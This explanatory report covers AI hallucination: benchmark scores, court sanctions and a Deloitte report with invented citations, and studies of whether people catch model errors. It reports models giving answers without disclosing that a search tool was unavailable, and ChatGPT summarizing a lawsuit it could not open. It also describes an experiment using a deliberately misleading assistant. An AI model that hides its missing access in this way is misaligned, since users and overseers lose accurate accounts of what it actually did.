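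In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the first version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Across 86 models, scores on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorized the published ones.

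The page gives the leading models' figures for each measure, from which the shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated. For example, a model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score. Where the company gives too few figures to calculate an exact share, the table shows the limits they imply.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
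| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | v1 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | v1.1 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | at most 48% | 2–4% | about half or more |

(The models ran in their high or maximum reasoning settings where they have them, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

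GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy in 2025, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the first version of the test. It was also wrong on more than a third of the questions and almost never declined to answer.

Google's results changed the most. The 2025 paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a model whose good accuracy masked its tendency to guess. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the site. It gave up some correct answers to achieve this, and answered fewer than half the questions correctly, but its results show that a developer can make a very capable model decline to answer instead of guessing.

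### More right answers and more wrong ones

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. On a hundred of these questions, Fable 5.1 would give about nine more right answers than Carbon, but also about seventeen more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks above Carbon on accuracy but below it on net score, with 46 points to Carbon's 54.

The chance that an answer is wrong is the useful number for someone who has just received one. Excluding partial answers and abstentions, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers to these questions was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

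Which model is better depends on what an error costs. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 wins by nine points. The two are level when a wrong answer costs about half a point, and Carbon wins at any higher penalty. At the 3-point penalty for a threshold of 75 percent, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. (This only reweights the answers the models gave. A model that had instructions to expect a 3-point penalty might have declined more often.)

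A researcher who checks every answer against a source might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, because a wrong answer wastes a few minutes of her time and a right one may save her an hour. But the organizers who canceled Ashley MacIsaac's concert after reading one AI summary would have been better off with a system that declined to answer.

Neither rate applies directly to everyday use. The questions are difficult, Artificial Analysis has removed the easy ones, and the models could not look anything up. Most people ask easier questions, and many use products that search.

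### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is not among the three best models on any of the AA-Omniscience measures above. OpenAI once reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, but the hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes neither PersonQA nor SimpleQA. OpenAI instead tests Astra on real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures whether Astra's answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include whether Astra could search.

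According to OpenAI, Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is much less likely to repeat the errors that were reported. The gains are largest when the model spends little time reasoning. This test has an advantage over trivia questions because it uses questions people actually asked.

The test also favors new models. OpenAI chose conversations that an earlier model had failed on, so a new model with the same overall error rate but different weaknesses would look like an improvement. Conversations that the earlier model got right and Astra gets wrong would never enter the sample. The test also can't show how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns, because it consists of unusually error-prone cases. It doesn't give Astra's rates of right, wrong and declined answers about real people.

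The same document includes a test that bears more directly on guessing. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, with the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that the tool was missing. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. ChatGPT did something similar in the Walters case, when it summarized a lawsuit it could not open. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions that normally discourage such behavior in its products, so these failures should be less common for users than in the test.

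## Court filings and a government report with invented sources

Most chatbots warn users that an answer may be wrong. When a consultant or a lawyer copies the answer into a document and signs it, the warning disappears, and readers reasonably assume that a professional has checked the contents. That assumption was wrong for a report to the Australian government in 2025 and in well over a thousand court cases.

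### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs a computer system that automatically penalizes people on unemployment benefits, for example by pausing their payments. On December 23, 2024, the department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the system followed the law and the department's policy, according to a document that the Department of Finance released under freedom-of-information law. The department paid 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000), as Newsday (2025) reports, and published the final report on its website in July 2025.

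Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm in August. He had found more than a dozen invented items attributed to his colleagues, according to Cyber Daily. The references looked like any others, so most readers would not have questioned them, but Rudge knew the field and the people in it. He told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media.

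The errors included three academic references that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names the case as Deanna Amato v Commonwealth and calls the case itself fabricated, but the other reports describe only the quotation as invented. The difference matters for checking because a search for a real case's name will find it, so a checker has to read the judgment to discover that the quotation is false.

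On Friday, October 3, the department quietly replaced the report. The replacement removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the Australian Financial Review's article. The new version's methods section also disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. On its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

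Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. It did not say that AI had caused the errors, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, a copy of The Guardian's article. Still, perfectly formatted references to nonexistent papers are typical of a language model working without sources, and other causes seem unlikely.

The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed. This is plausible for the parts about computer code, which don't depend on academic papers. Rudge disagreed. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes him as saying that the foundation of the report was "a flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". His objection is strongest for the legal parts, since Deloitte's job was partly to compare the system with the law, and it had misquoted a court. A reader who finds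 one invented judgment also can't tell how carefully Deloitte treated everything else.

Deloitte wrote the text, and the department accepted and published it. Anyone at either organization who had looked for the three papers would have failed to find them, so either nobody looked or nobody acted on the result. The article on the revised report notes that Deloitte itself stresses human review of AI output. The department could easily have assumed that a fee of that size included checking the footnotes. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* reports that an Australian senator, Deborah O'Neill, blamed Deloitte's staff and called it a "human intelligence problem".

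Removing the errors also took several attempts. DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* includes a letter from a deputy secretary to Deloitte about errors in the final report and the statement of assurance. On February 3, 2026, DEWR replaced the corrected report with another corrected version.

### From Mata v. Avianca to a patent case in Kansas

In 2023, two years before Deloitte's report, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose a motion in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side could not find the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose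 name appeared on a fake opinion.

A February 2026 ruling shows how people who never use a chatbot can miss the error. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas sanctioned lawyers for Lexos, a company that holds patents on changing the cursor image on a website. The two sides had agreed on a definition of "cursor image", but Lexos's technical expert left out half of it in his report. Overstock, an online retailer, asked the court to exclude his testimony.

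Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years of experience, wrote Lexos's reply. After a first draft, he asked ChatGPT to find appeals-court decisions that fit the facts. After a second draft, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order denying Overstock's request, "with caselaw support" for the view that an accidental, unimportant mistake should not disqualify an expert. Because the prompt already contained the conclusion, a model continuing from it would write an order that reached that conclusion and cited cases in support, whether or not any court had ruled that way.

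Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems in the brief. One case, Hockett v. City of Topeka, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had heard. The other cases were real, but several of the quotations were invented, and some decisions supported the opposite conclusion. The brief quoted one appeals court as holding that judges should not exclude an expert simply for using an incorrect definition. In the real decision, the court approved excluding expert evidence for that reason. A clerk who checked only whether each case existed would have caught Hockett and perhaps one wrong citation, but missed nearly all the other problems.

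Five lawyers signed both the brief and a second one, into which Seth had copied some of the same material. None of the five had checked the citations.

| Signer | What he did with the two briefs | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT for case law and did not tell the others | $5,000 |
| Lead attorney | Never looked at either brief | $3,000 |
| Senior counsel at the lead attorney's firm | Never reviewed either brief and was abroad on vacation | $3,000 |
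| Local counsel in Kansas | Read both on the day they were due, but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Associate at the lead attorney's firm | Drafted other passages, added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None |

Each of them had a reason to trust the citations. The associate was Seth's junior colleague and wasn't expected to question his research. The lead attorney's firm banned AI tools, and its lawyers had no reason to think that Seth, who worked elsewhere, was using one. The local lawyer relied on the drafters. He had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, but he noticed no problems in this one. Seth, whose mother and aunt were dying at the time, said he had meant to check, and may have believed he already had.

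Overstock's lawyers found the errors by looking up the cases, and they filed a table of the false and misleading citations with their next brief. Eight days later, Lexos asked to submit a corrected version, and Seth admitted what he had done. Robinson learned of the problem only several months later, when she reached the motions, because nothing in the court's list of filings mentioned it.

She refused to let Lexos substitute better cases. The company could only refile its argument without the offending citations, which left it with three. She also revoked Seth's permission to appear in the case and ordered him to report himself to the lawyer disciplinary authorities in his home states. The associate received only the public reprimand that all five received.

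Robinson did not object to the use of AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and she held that signers cannot delegate this duty. She called Seth's promise never to use AI for case law again insufficient because it included no procedure for checking, and she objected to the other firm's ban for the same reason. She also pointed out that the lawyers who hadn't read the briefs did not have to sign them.

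Deloitte's case followed much the same course, but the government report is more worrying because nobody had the job of looking for its mistakes. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong interest in finding errors and pays people to look for them. The errors in Deloitte's report came to light because an academic happened to read a long document about welfare software and recognized his colleagues' names.

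### Asking the AI to check itself

Some lawyers had another AI tool check their citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review without looking up the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did the brief he tried to file next.

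In February 2026, Judge Katherine Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The default judgment was unusually severe, and the client had written none of the false citations.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk read a first draft written with Claude and caught several invented quotations. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

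The clerk's check had worked, but asking Claude for a correction undid it, because a model without access to the decisions can only replace one plausible quotation with another. Software can do better if it looks up each citation in a legal database, and Charlotin has built such a checker. But a tool with access to real decisions can still get them wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research tools produced false information in 17 to 33 percent of answers. Those figures are probably out of date, but error rates would have to be much lower before a lawyer could skip the check.

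Some people rely on an AI answer without opening a chatbot. In November 2026, The Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to an excerpt reproduced in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A firm's ban on chatbots would not prevent this unless it also covered the AI summaries above search results.

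### What the database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began collecting these cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for the courts. By November 23, 2026, he had collected 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through tips from readers, targeted searches and software that extracts the details.

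Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. He leaves out false citations that have nothing to do with AI. Invented court decisions are the most common entry, but the database also includes false quotations and made-up arguments.

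A filing therefore has to get through several stages before it counts:

cases in the database = filings × share with invented material × share that someone notices × share that a court writes about × share that Charlotin finds

Only the second term is the error rate, and the database doesn't measure it. Nobody knows how many filings contain invented material that the other side and the judge both missed. Courts also handle some errors without a written decision. The last term varies by country, and Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Of his 1,600 cases in June 2026, 1,116 were American, 173 Canadian and 59 British. These figures can't show that American lawyers are more careless than British ones.

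Other trackers give different totals. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. A Canadian database had 284 decisions by November 4, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

The trend in Charlotin's figures is encouraging. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which fits the newest models' progress on tests of factual recall. He also told Robert that, all things considered, there are not that many cases. His opinion deserves some weight, partly because he offers a tool for finding such errors and so would gain more from alarm.

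But the counts for the latest quarters may still rise. Between May 17 and November 23, the database grew by 879 cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, and decisions were spread evenly over the second quarter, about 700 of the new entries date from that period and the rest are older decisions that Charlotin found late. Decisions also come long after the filings. Lexos's lawyers filed their briefs in July 2025 and Robinson ruled in February 2026, so a fall in decisions during 2026 partly reflects what lawyers did in 2025.

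The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) argues that false quotations and false statements of law now cause much of the trouble and are harder to discover than nonexistent cases. Ten of the eleven problems in the Lexos brief were of this kind. If people miss more of them, the count will fall even if the number of faulty filings doesn't.

In Canada, the number of such decisions rose from 8 in 2024 to 104 in 2025 and 146 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People who represented themselves were involved in 83 percent of these cases, and they also account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford that Willison quotes. They often can't afford a lawyer, and they have no colleague to read a draft. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, has noticed that their filings are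 now better written but contain more fictitious references, which the courts have to check one by one. Because AI has improved the writing but not the research, judges have lost a sign that they should read a filing with care.

### What courts and firms now require

The basic duty is older than chatbots, but courts and professional bodies now state it explicitly for AI. American Bar Association guidance from 2024 makes managing lawyers responsible for clear AI policies and supervisors responsible for training. The Texas bar's ethics committee tells lawyers to verify every response from an AI tool. UNC Law Library reports that a new Florida court rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement is important because it covers real cases cited with invented quotations.

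A speaker quoted by the ABA Journal said that lawyers who discover a false citation after filing should write to the court at once. Judges seem to treat candor as a reason for leniency. Robinson fined the local lawyer a third of what she fined the two who admitted no fault, though he was the one who had filed the briefs. The federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 for hallucinated citations and for answering evasively when it asked about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*).

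Firms have mostly responded by requiring permission to use AI and checks on its output. The local lawyer's firm in the Lexos case now allows generative AI only with the consent of the client and the responsible partner, and the author must verify everything the AI produces. The firm was also preparing a rule requiring its lawyers to check every citation themselves when they file on behalf of lawyers from elsewhere. This would close the gap that let the Lexos briefs through, because it makes a named person responsible for the check. A Philadelphia judge ordered a sanctioned lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

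The most severe penalties have become harsher. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) reports that a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with thirty years of experience announced his resignation in March 2026 over a brief with fabricated quotations, and that one of the largest American law firms paid more than $55,000 in another case. In November the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years, the first time it had used its rule allowing such bans. UA.News' *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years* (2026) reports that a quick search of the court's free database would have exposed some of her errors.

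Most people who file invented citations face much milder consequences. In Canada, 77 percent of the cases ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an American appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted a penalty. Based on the figures in Langham (2026), American courts imposed monetary sanctions in about 19 percent of the 2025 cases and 9 percent of those from the first seven months of 2026. The rate may have dropped because a larger share of the people filing had no lawyer, and judges are often reluctant to fine such people.

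There is little evidence that any of this deters people. The Avianca case made headlines around the world in 2023, yet the number of recorded American cases rose from 11 that year to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", despite the news stories, training courses and pleas from judges. Neither the rise nor the later decline shows whether the fines worked, because far more people used chatbots during the rise and the models improved during the decline. A fairer test would compare filings in courts that adopted a rule like Florida's with filings in similar courts that did not, and would check a random sample of citations instead of waiting for an opponent to complain.

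## Whether people catch a model's errors

Courts, bar associations and Deloitte itself broadly agree that the remedy for invented citations is for a person to check the output. This *human oversight* requires someone with the means, time and authority to check an AI's output and reject it before it has any effect. It also assumes that people notice errors when they look for them. Researchers have tested that assumption many times, and the results depend heavily on what the person has to look at.

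### Judging an answer by how it reads

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Each participant saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Participants had little other information to judge by, because the multiple-choice questions were too hard for most non-experts and the people who got trivia questions were told not to look anything up. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, based on its token probabilities.

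They then compared how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

score = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the participants' scored about 0.6. So the models' output contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but participants got very little of it from the text.

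In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Explanations that included "I am not sure" made people less confident in an answer. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. People then got better at recognizing doubtful answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. A person can correctly doubt an answer without knowing a better one. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions.

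### Fact-checking with an assistant that is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false. Other volunteers had based the claims on Wikipedia and worded them to be as misleading as possible. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw Wikipedia passages, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. ChatGPT was right about 78 percent of the claims.

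| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations and the passages helped about equally, with 74 and 73 percent of judgments correct. People took one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, the accuracy of people who read its explanation dropped to 35 percent, lower than that of people who had no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the drop to 35 percent was statistically significant.

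In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking much easier for participants. They showed 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with a language model's verdict, the model's stated certainty and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones.

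Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither. Participants still accepted more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts, even though they had been told that their job was to decide whether to rely on it. They also rejected about a quarter of the correct verdicts, which would have taken them extra time in real work.

Written explanations made people less likely to read the evidence. In the group without them, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the two groups with explanations. The explanations did not measurably change how often people used a wrong verdict, probably because the documents were so close at hand.

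Links to sources can also help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But in an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The researchers in that experiment had picked good sources, whereas a chatbot may cite bad ones. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or made up. That trust usually falls once people check the references.

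### Displaying the model's doubt

If people can't see a model's uncertainty in its prose, a developer could display it separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways to do this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. The 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that got four right and four wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw red shading on uncertain words, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open the model's links or search Google.

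None of the displays made people more accurate. All four groups got between 62 and 66 percent of the questions right, with no significant difference between them. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, in 73 percent of cases instead of 67.

The uncertainty diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. One explained that the tool had already summarized "all key information". People can apparently mistake a detailed display of uncertainty for a check that someone has already done.

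This study is not a fair test of how much a good uncertainty score could help, because the researchers used the model's real scores, and models are often confident when they are wrong. The questions were also hard enough that people who checked the answers could still get them wrong. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got only half the answers right.

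### Experience without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an unreliable chatbot by using it. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts by themselves. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

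When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the always-right one did so 38 percent of the time. People generally started with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of errors.

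The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong and used an assistant that was deliberately trying to mislead them, so the 48 percent is not a forecast for ordinary chatbots. The effect of feedback is more relevant here. Arve Hjalmar Holmen knew immediately that ChatGPT's story about him was false, but a stranger who read it might never have found out. Such a reader could use chatbots for years, accept several false claims about people, and reasonably report that the chatbots had always been reliable.

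### What people say about trust and links

Surveys give a rough idea of how people behave outside experiments. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) describes a May 2025 survey of 2,000 British adults. Just over a third said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, and half of those under 35 did. The foreword to the EBU and BBC study describes them as people who "completely trust" AI to do so, but the full survey report leaves out "completely", so the foreword may overstate the result.

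In the same survey, 64 percent agreed that it was important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38 percent agreed they would question an AI summary. One man over 55 told the researchers that "most of us skim and don't notice small errors".

Other surveys find much less trust. According to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that a fifth of people globally, and only 6 percent in Britain, trusted answers from AI chatbots. That survey concerned news, which few British people get from chatbots. Among people who use them for news, 44 percent trust what they get, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. People who distrust chatbots mostly avoid them, so those who read the answers are less inclined to check them than the national averages suggest.

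*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey in which only 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI Overview. Ipsos ran the survey for a study by the AOP, an association of online publishers, who lose visitors when people don't click.

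Surveys with different questions find more clicking. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) covers six countries. According to a Social Science Research Council summary, it found that a third of people consistently click the links in AI search answers, while 28 percent rarely or never do. GIJN quotes the 2026 Reuters report as finding that 42 percent of chatbot users "always or often" click through to the original news. The Decoder gives 4 percent, probably by mistake, for what seems to be the same finding.

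All of these figures are self-reported, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Even by the most favorable figure, more than half of chatbot users don't regularly open the source.

### Why people don't check

Checking takes time, and most answers people get are right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, reading the passages took a minute and a half longer per claim than reading ChatGPT's explanation. At that rate, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would spend an extra half hour checking, and on most days would find nothing wrong. Skipping the check is often sensible for a single question, but it becomes a bad habit when the same person also skips it for an answer that accuses someone of a crime.

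People also pay less attention when errors are rare. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, a batch of 50 will contain one error on average, and has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none. After weeks of checking such batches, a person can easily open the link, see a familiar name and move on. The experiments on wrong verdicts and displayed doubt can't measure this effect, because half of the AI's answers in them were wrong, and people who see errors often stay alert. In an office where one answer in fifty is wrong, people probably catch a smaller share of the errors. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

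Even an attentive reader needs something to check a model's answer against. The local lawyer in the Lexos case read both briefs and noticed nothing wrong, because the invented quotations looked real until someone checked them against the court decisions.

### People, an AI checker, and both together

If people are this unreliable, a second AI system with web search might catch errors better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Careful human raters first established which of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. Then 475 people recruited online checked the same sentences, doing whatever research they wanted.

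The AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They treated the share of runs that gave that verdict as the checker's confidence.

| Who checked the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority vote | 80.6% |
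| The AI checker | 87.7% |
| The AI checker, with people taking over where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

In the last two rows, people checked only the 280 sentences on which 62 percent or fewer of the AI's runs agreed. On these, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and people were right 71.3 percent. The AI kept the other 1,638 sentences, and the published figures imply that it was right on about 92.4 percent of them. The combined result is therefore:

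(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

The researchers picked the 62 percent cutoff because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the benefit might be slightly smaller on new ones.

People's accuracy depended heavily on what the AI showed them. Search results and quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the AI also showed its reasoning and verdict, people accepted its mistakes, as they had with ChatGPT's explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly found that people checked answers about as well with retrieved passages as with the full document, and faster, but were quick to accept errors when they saw a model's explanation.

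In a later round, the raters had more practice and got 82.7 percent right without help. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

These results make a strong case against having people check everything. The AI checker was more accurate than the average person by more than 12 percentage points, and it doesn't get tired. The best combination of human and AI checking avoided about 70 more errors than the AI alone, but each sentence needed ratings from several people, at about four minutes a rating. Each additional error avoided therefore took well over an hour of human work. However, the raters were not professional fact-checkers, who would probably have done better.

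An AI checker also has weaknesses that its accuracy doesn't show. In a small comparison, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automated tool did about as well as the participants, getting 44 of 45 verdicts right to their 42. But it never answered "unverifiable" for the one claim the researchers considered impossible to verify. This matters for claims about private people, because there may be no published evidence to confirm or refute them.

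Checkers can also reject true statements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines but called 20 percent of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65 percent. That model is very old, but Gemini made the same error in 2026 with the accurate article about the encyclical.

### Errors that models share

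The main argument against replacing people with a second model is that two models can make the same mistake. The chance that a false statement gets through is:

P(error gets through) = P(first model is wrong) × P(checker misses it | first model is wrong)

If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and a second model checking it misses 10 percent of those errors, 1 percent of answers will be wrong and approved. If both models learned from the same outdated text, the checker may miss nearly all of the errors, leaving close to 10 percent of answers wrong and approved.

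ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all denied in the same test that Leo XIV existed. Web search makes such shared errors less likely, but two models can still find the same misleading page. People share a model's errors too, as the organizers did when they canceled Ashley MacIsaac's concert. A good checker, whether a person or a program, needs a different source of information from the model's.

The other argument for human checking concerns responsibility rather than accuracy. When a false accusation costs someone a job or a concert, somebody has to explain the decision, correct it and perhaps pay compensation. Software can't take that responsibility, which is why the judge in Kansas fined the lawyers who had signed the briefs. But the person responsible doesn't have to check every sentence by hand. She can use software to find evidence and flag doubtful claims, then review those and the claims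 that could do the most harm.

### How to check a claim about a person

The Google summary that called MacIsaac a sex offender is a good example, because the crimes were apparently real and the identity was wrong. A check that would have caught this has four steps:

1. Write down the claim as a statement that is either true or false. The summary made several claims, including that a man named MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and that this man was the fiddler. Each needs its own check.
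2. Open a primary source that has a date. For a conviction, this is the court's record or judgment. For an office, it is the institution's own website, and for a quotation it is the document that supposedly contains it. A news report is second best, and ten reports that repeat one agency's story count as one.
3. Confirm the identity and the date. A name is not enough, so look for a date of birth, a home town or an occupation that also matches. Then make sure the source is recent enough, since a page from 2024 can't show who is pope now.
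4. Record the claim, the source and its date, the day of the check, who did it, and whether the source confirmed the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

The record should keep "not mentioned" separate from "false", because a person in a hurry can confuse the two as easily as a chatbot can. If a search finds no support for a serious accusation against a private person, that is a good reason not to repeat it, and the accused person should get a chance to respond.

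Asking the same chatbot again can warn of an error if the answers differ, but matching answers don't confirm a claim, because the model may make the same error every time. A chatbot can help a person check a claim by finding documents, as long as the person opens them.

### What a check is worth

Nobody needs to do all this for every answer. The decision depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and what the check costs. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a claim is false, that acting on a false claim would cause 5,000 dollars of harm, and that a check costs 10 dollars of someone's time. (These figures are invented.) Then:

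expected loss without a check = 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 dollars

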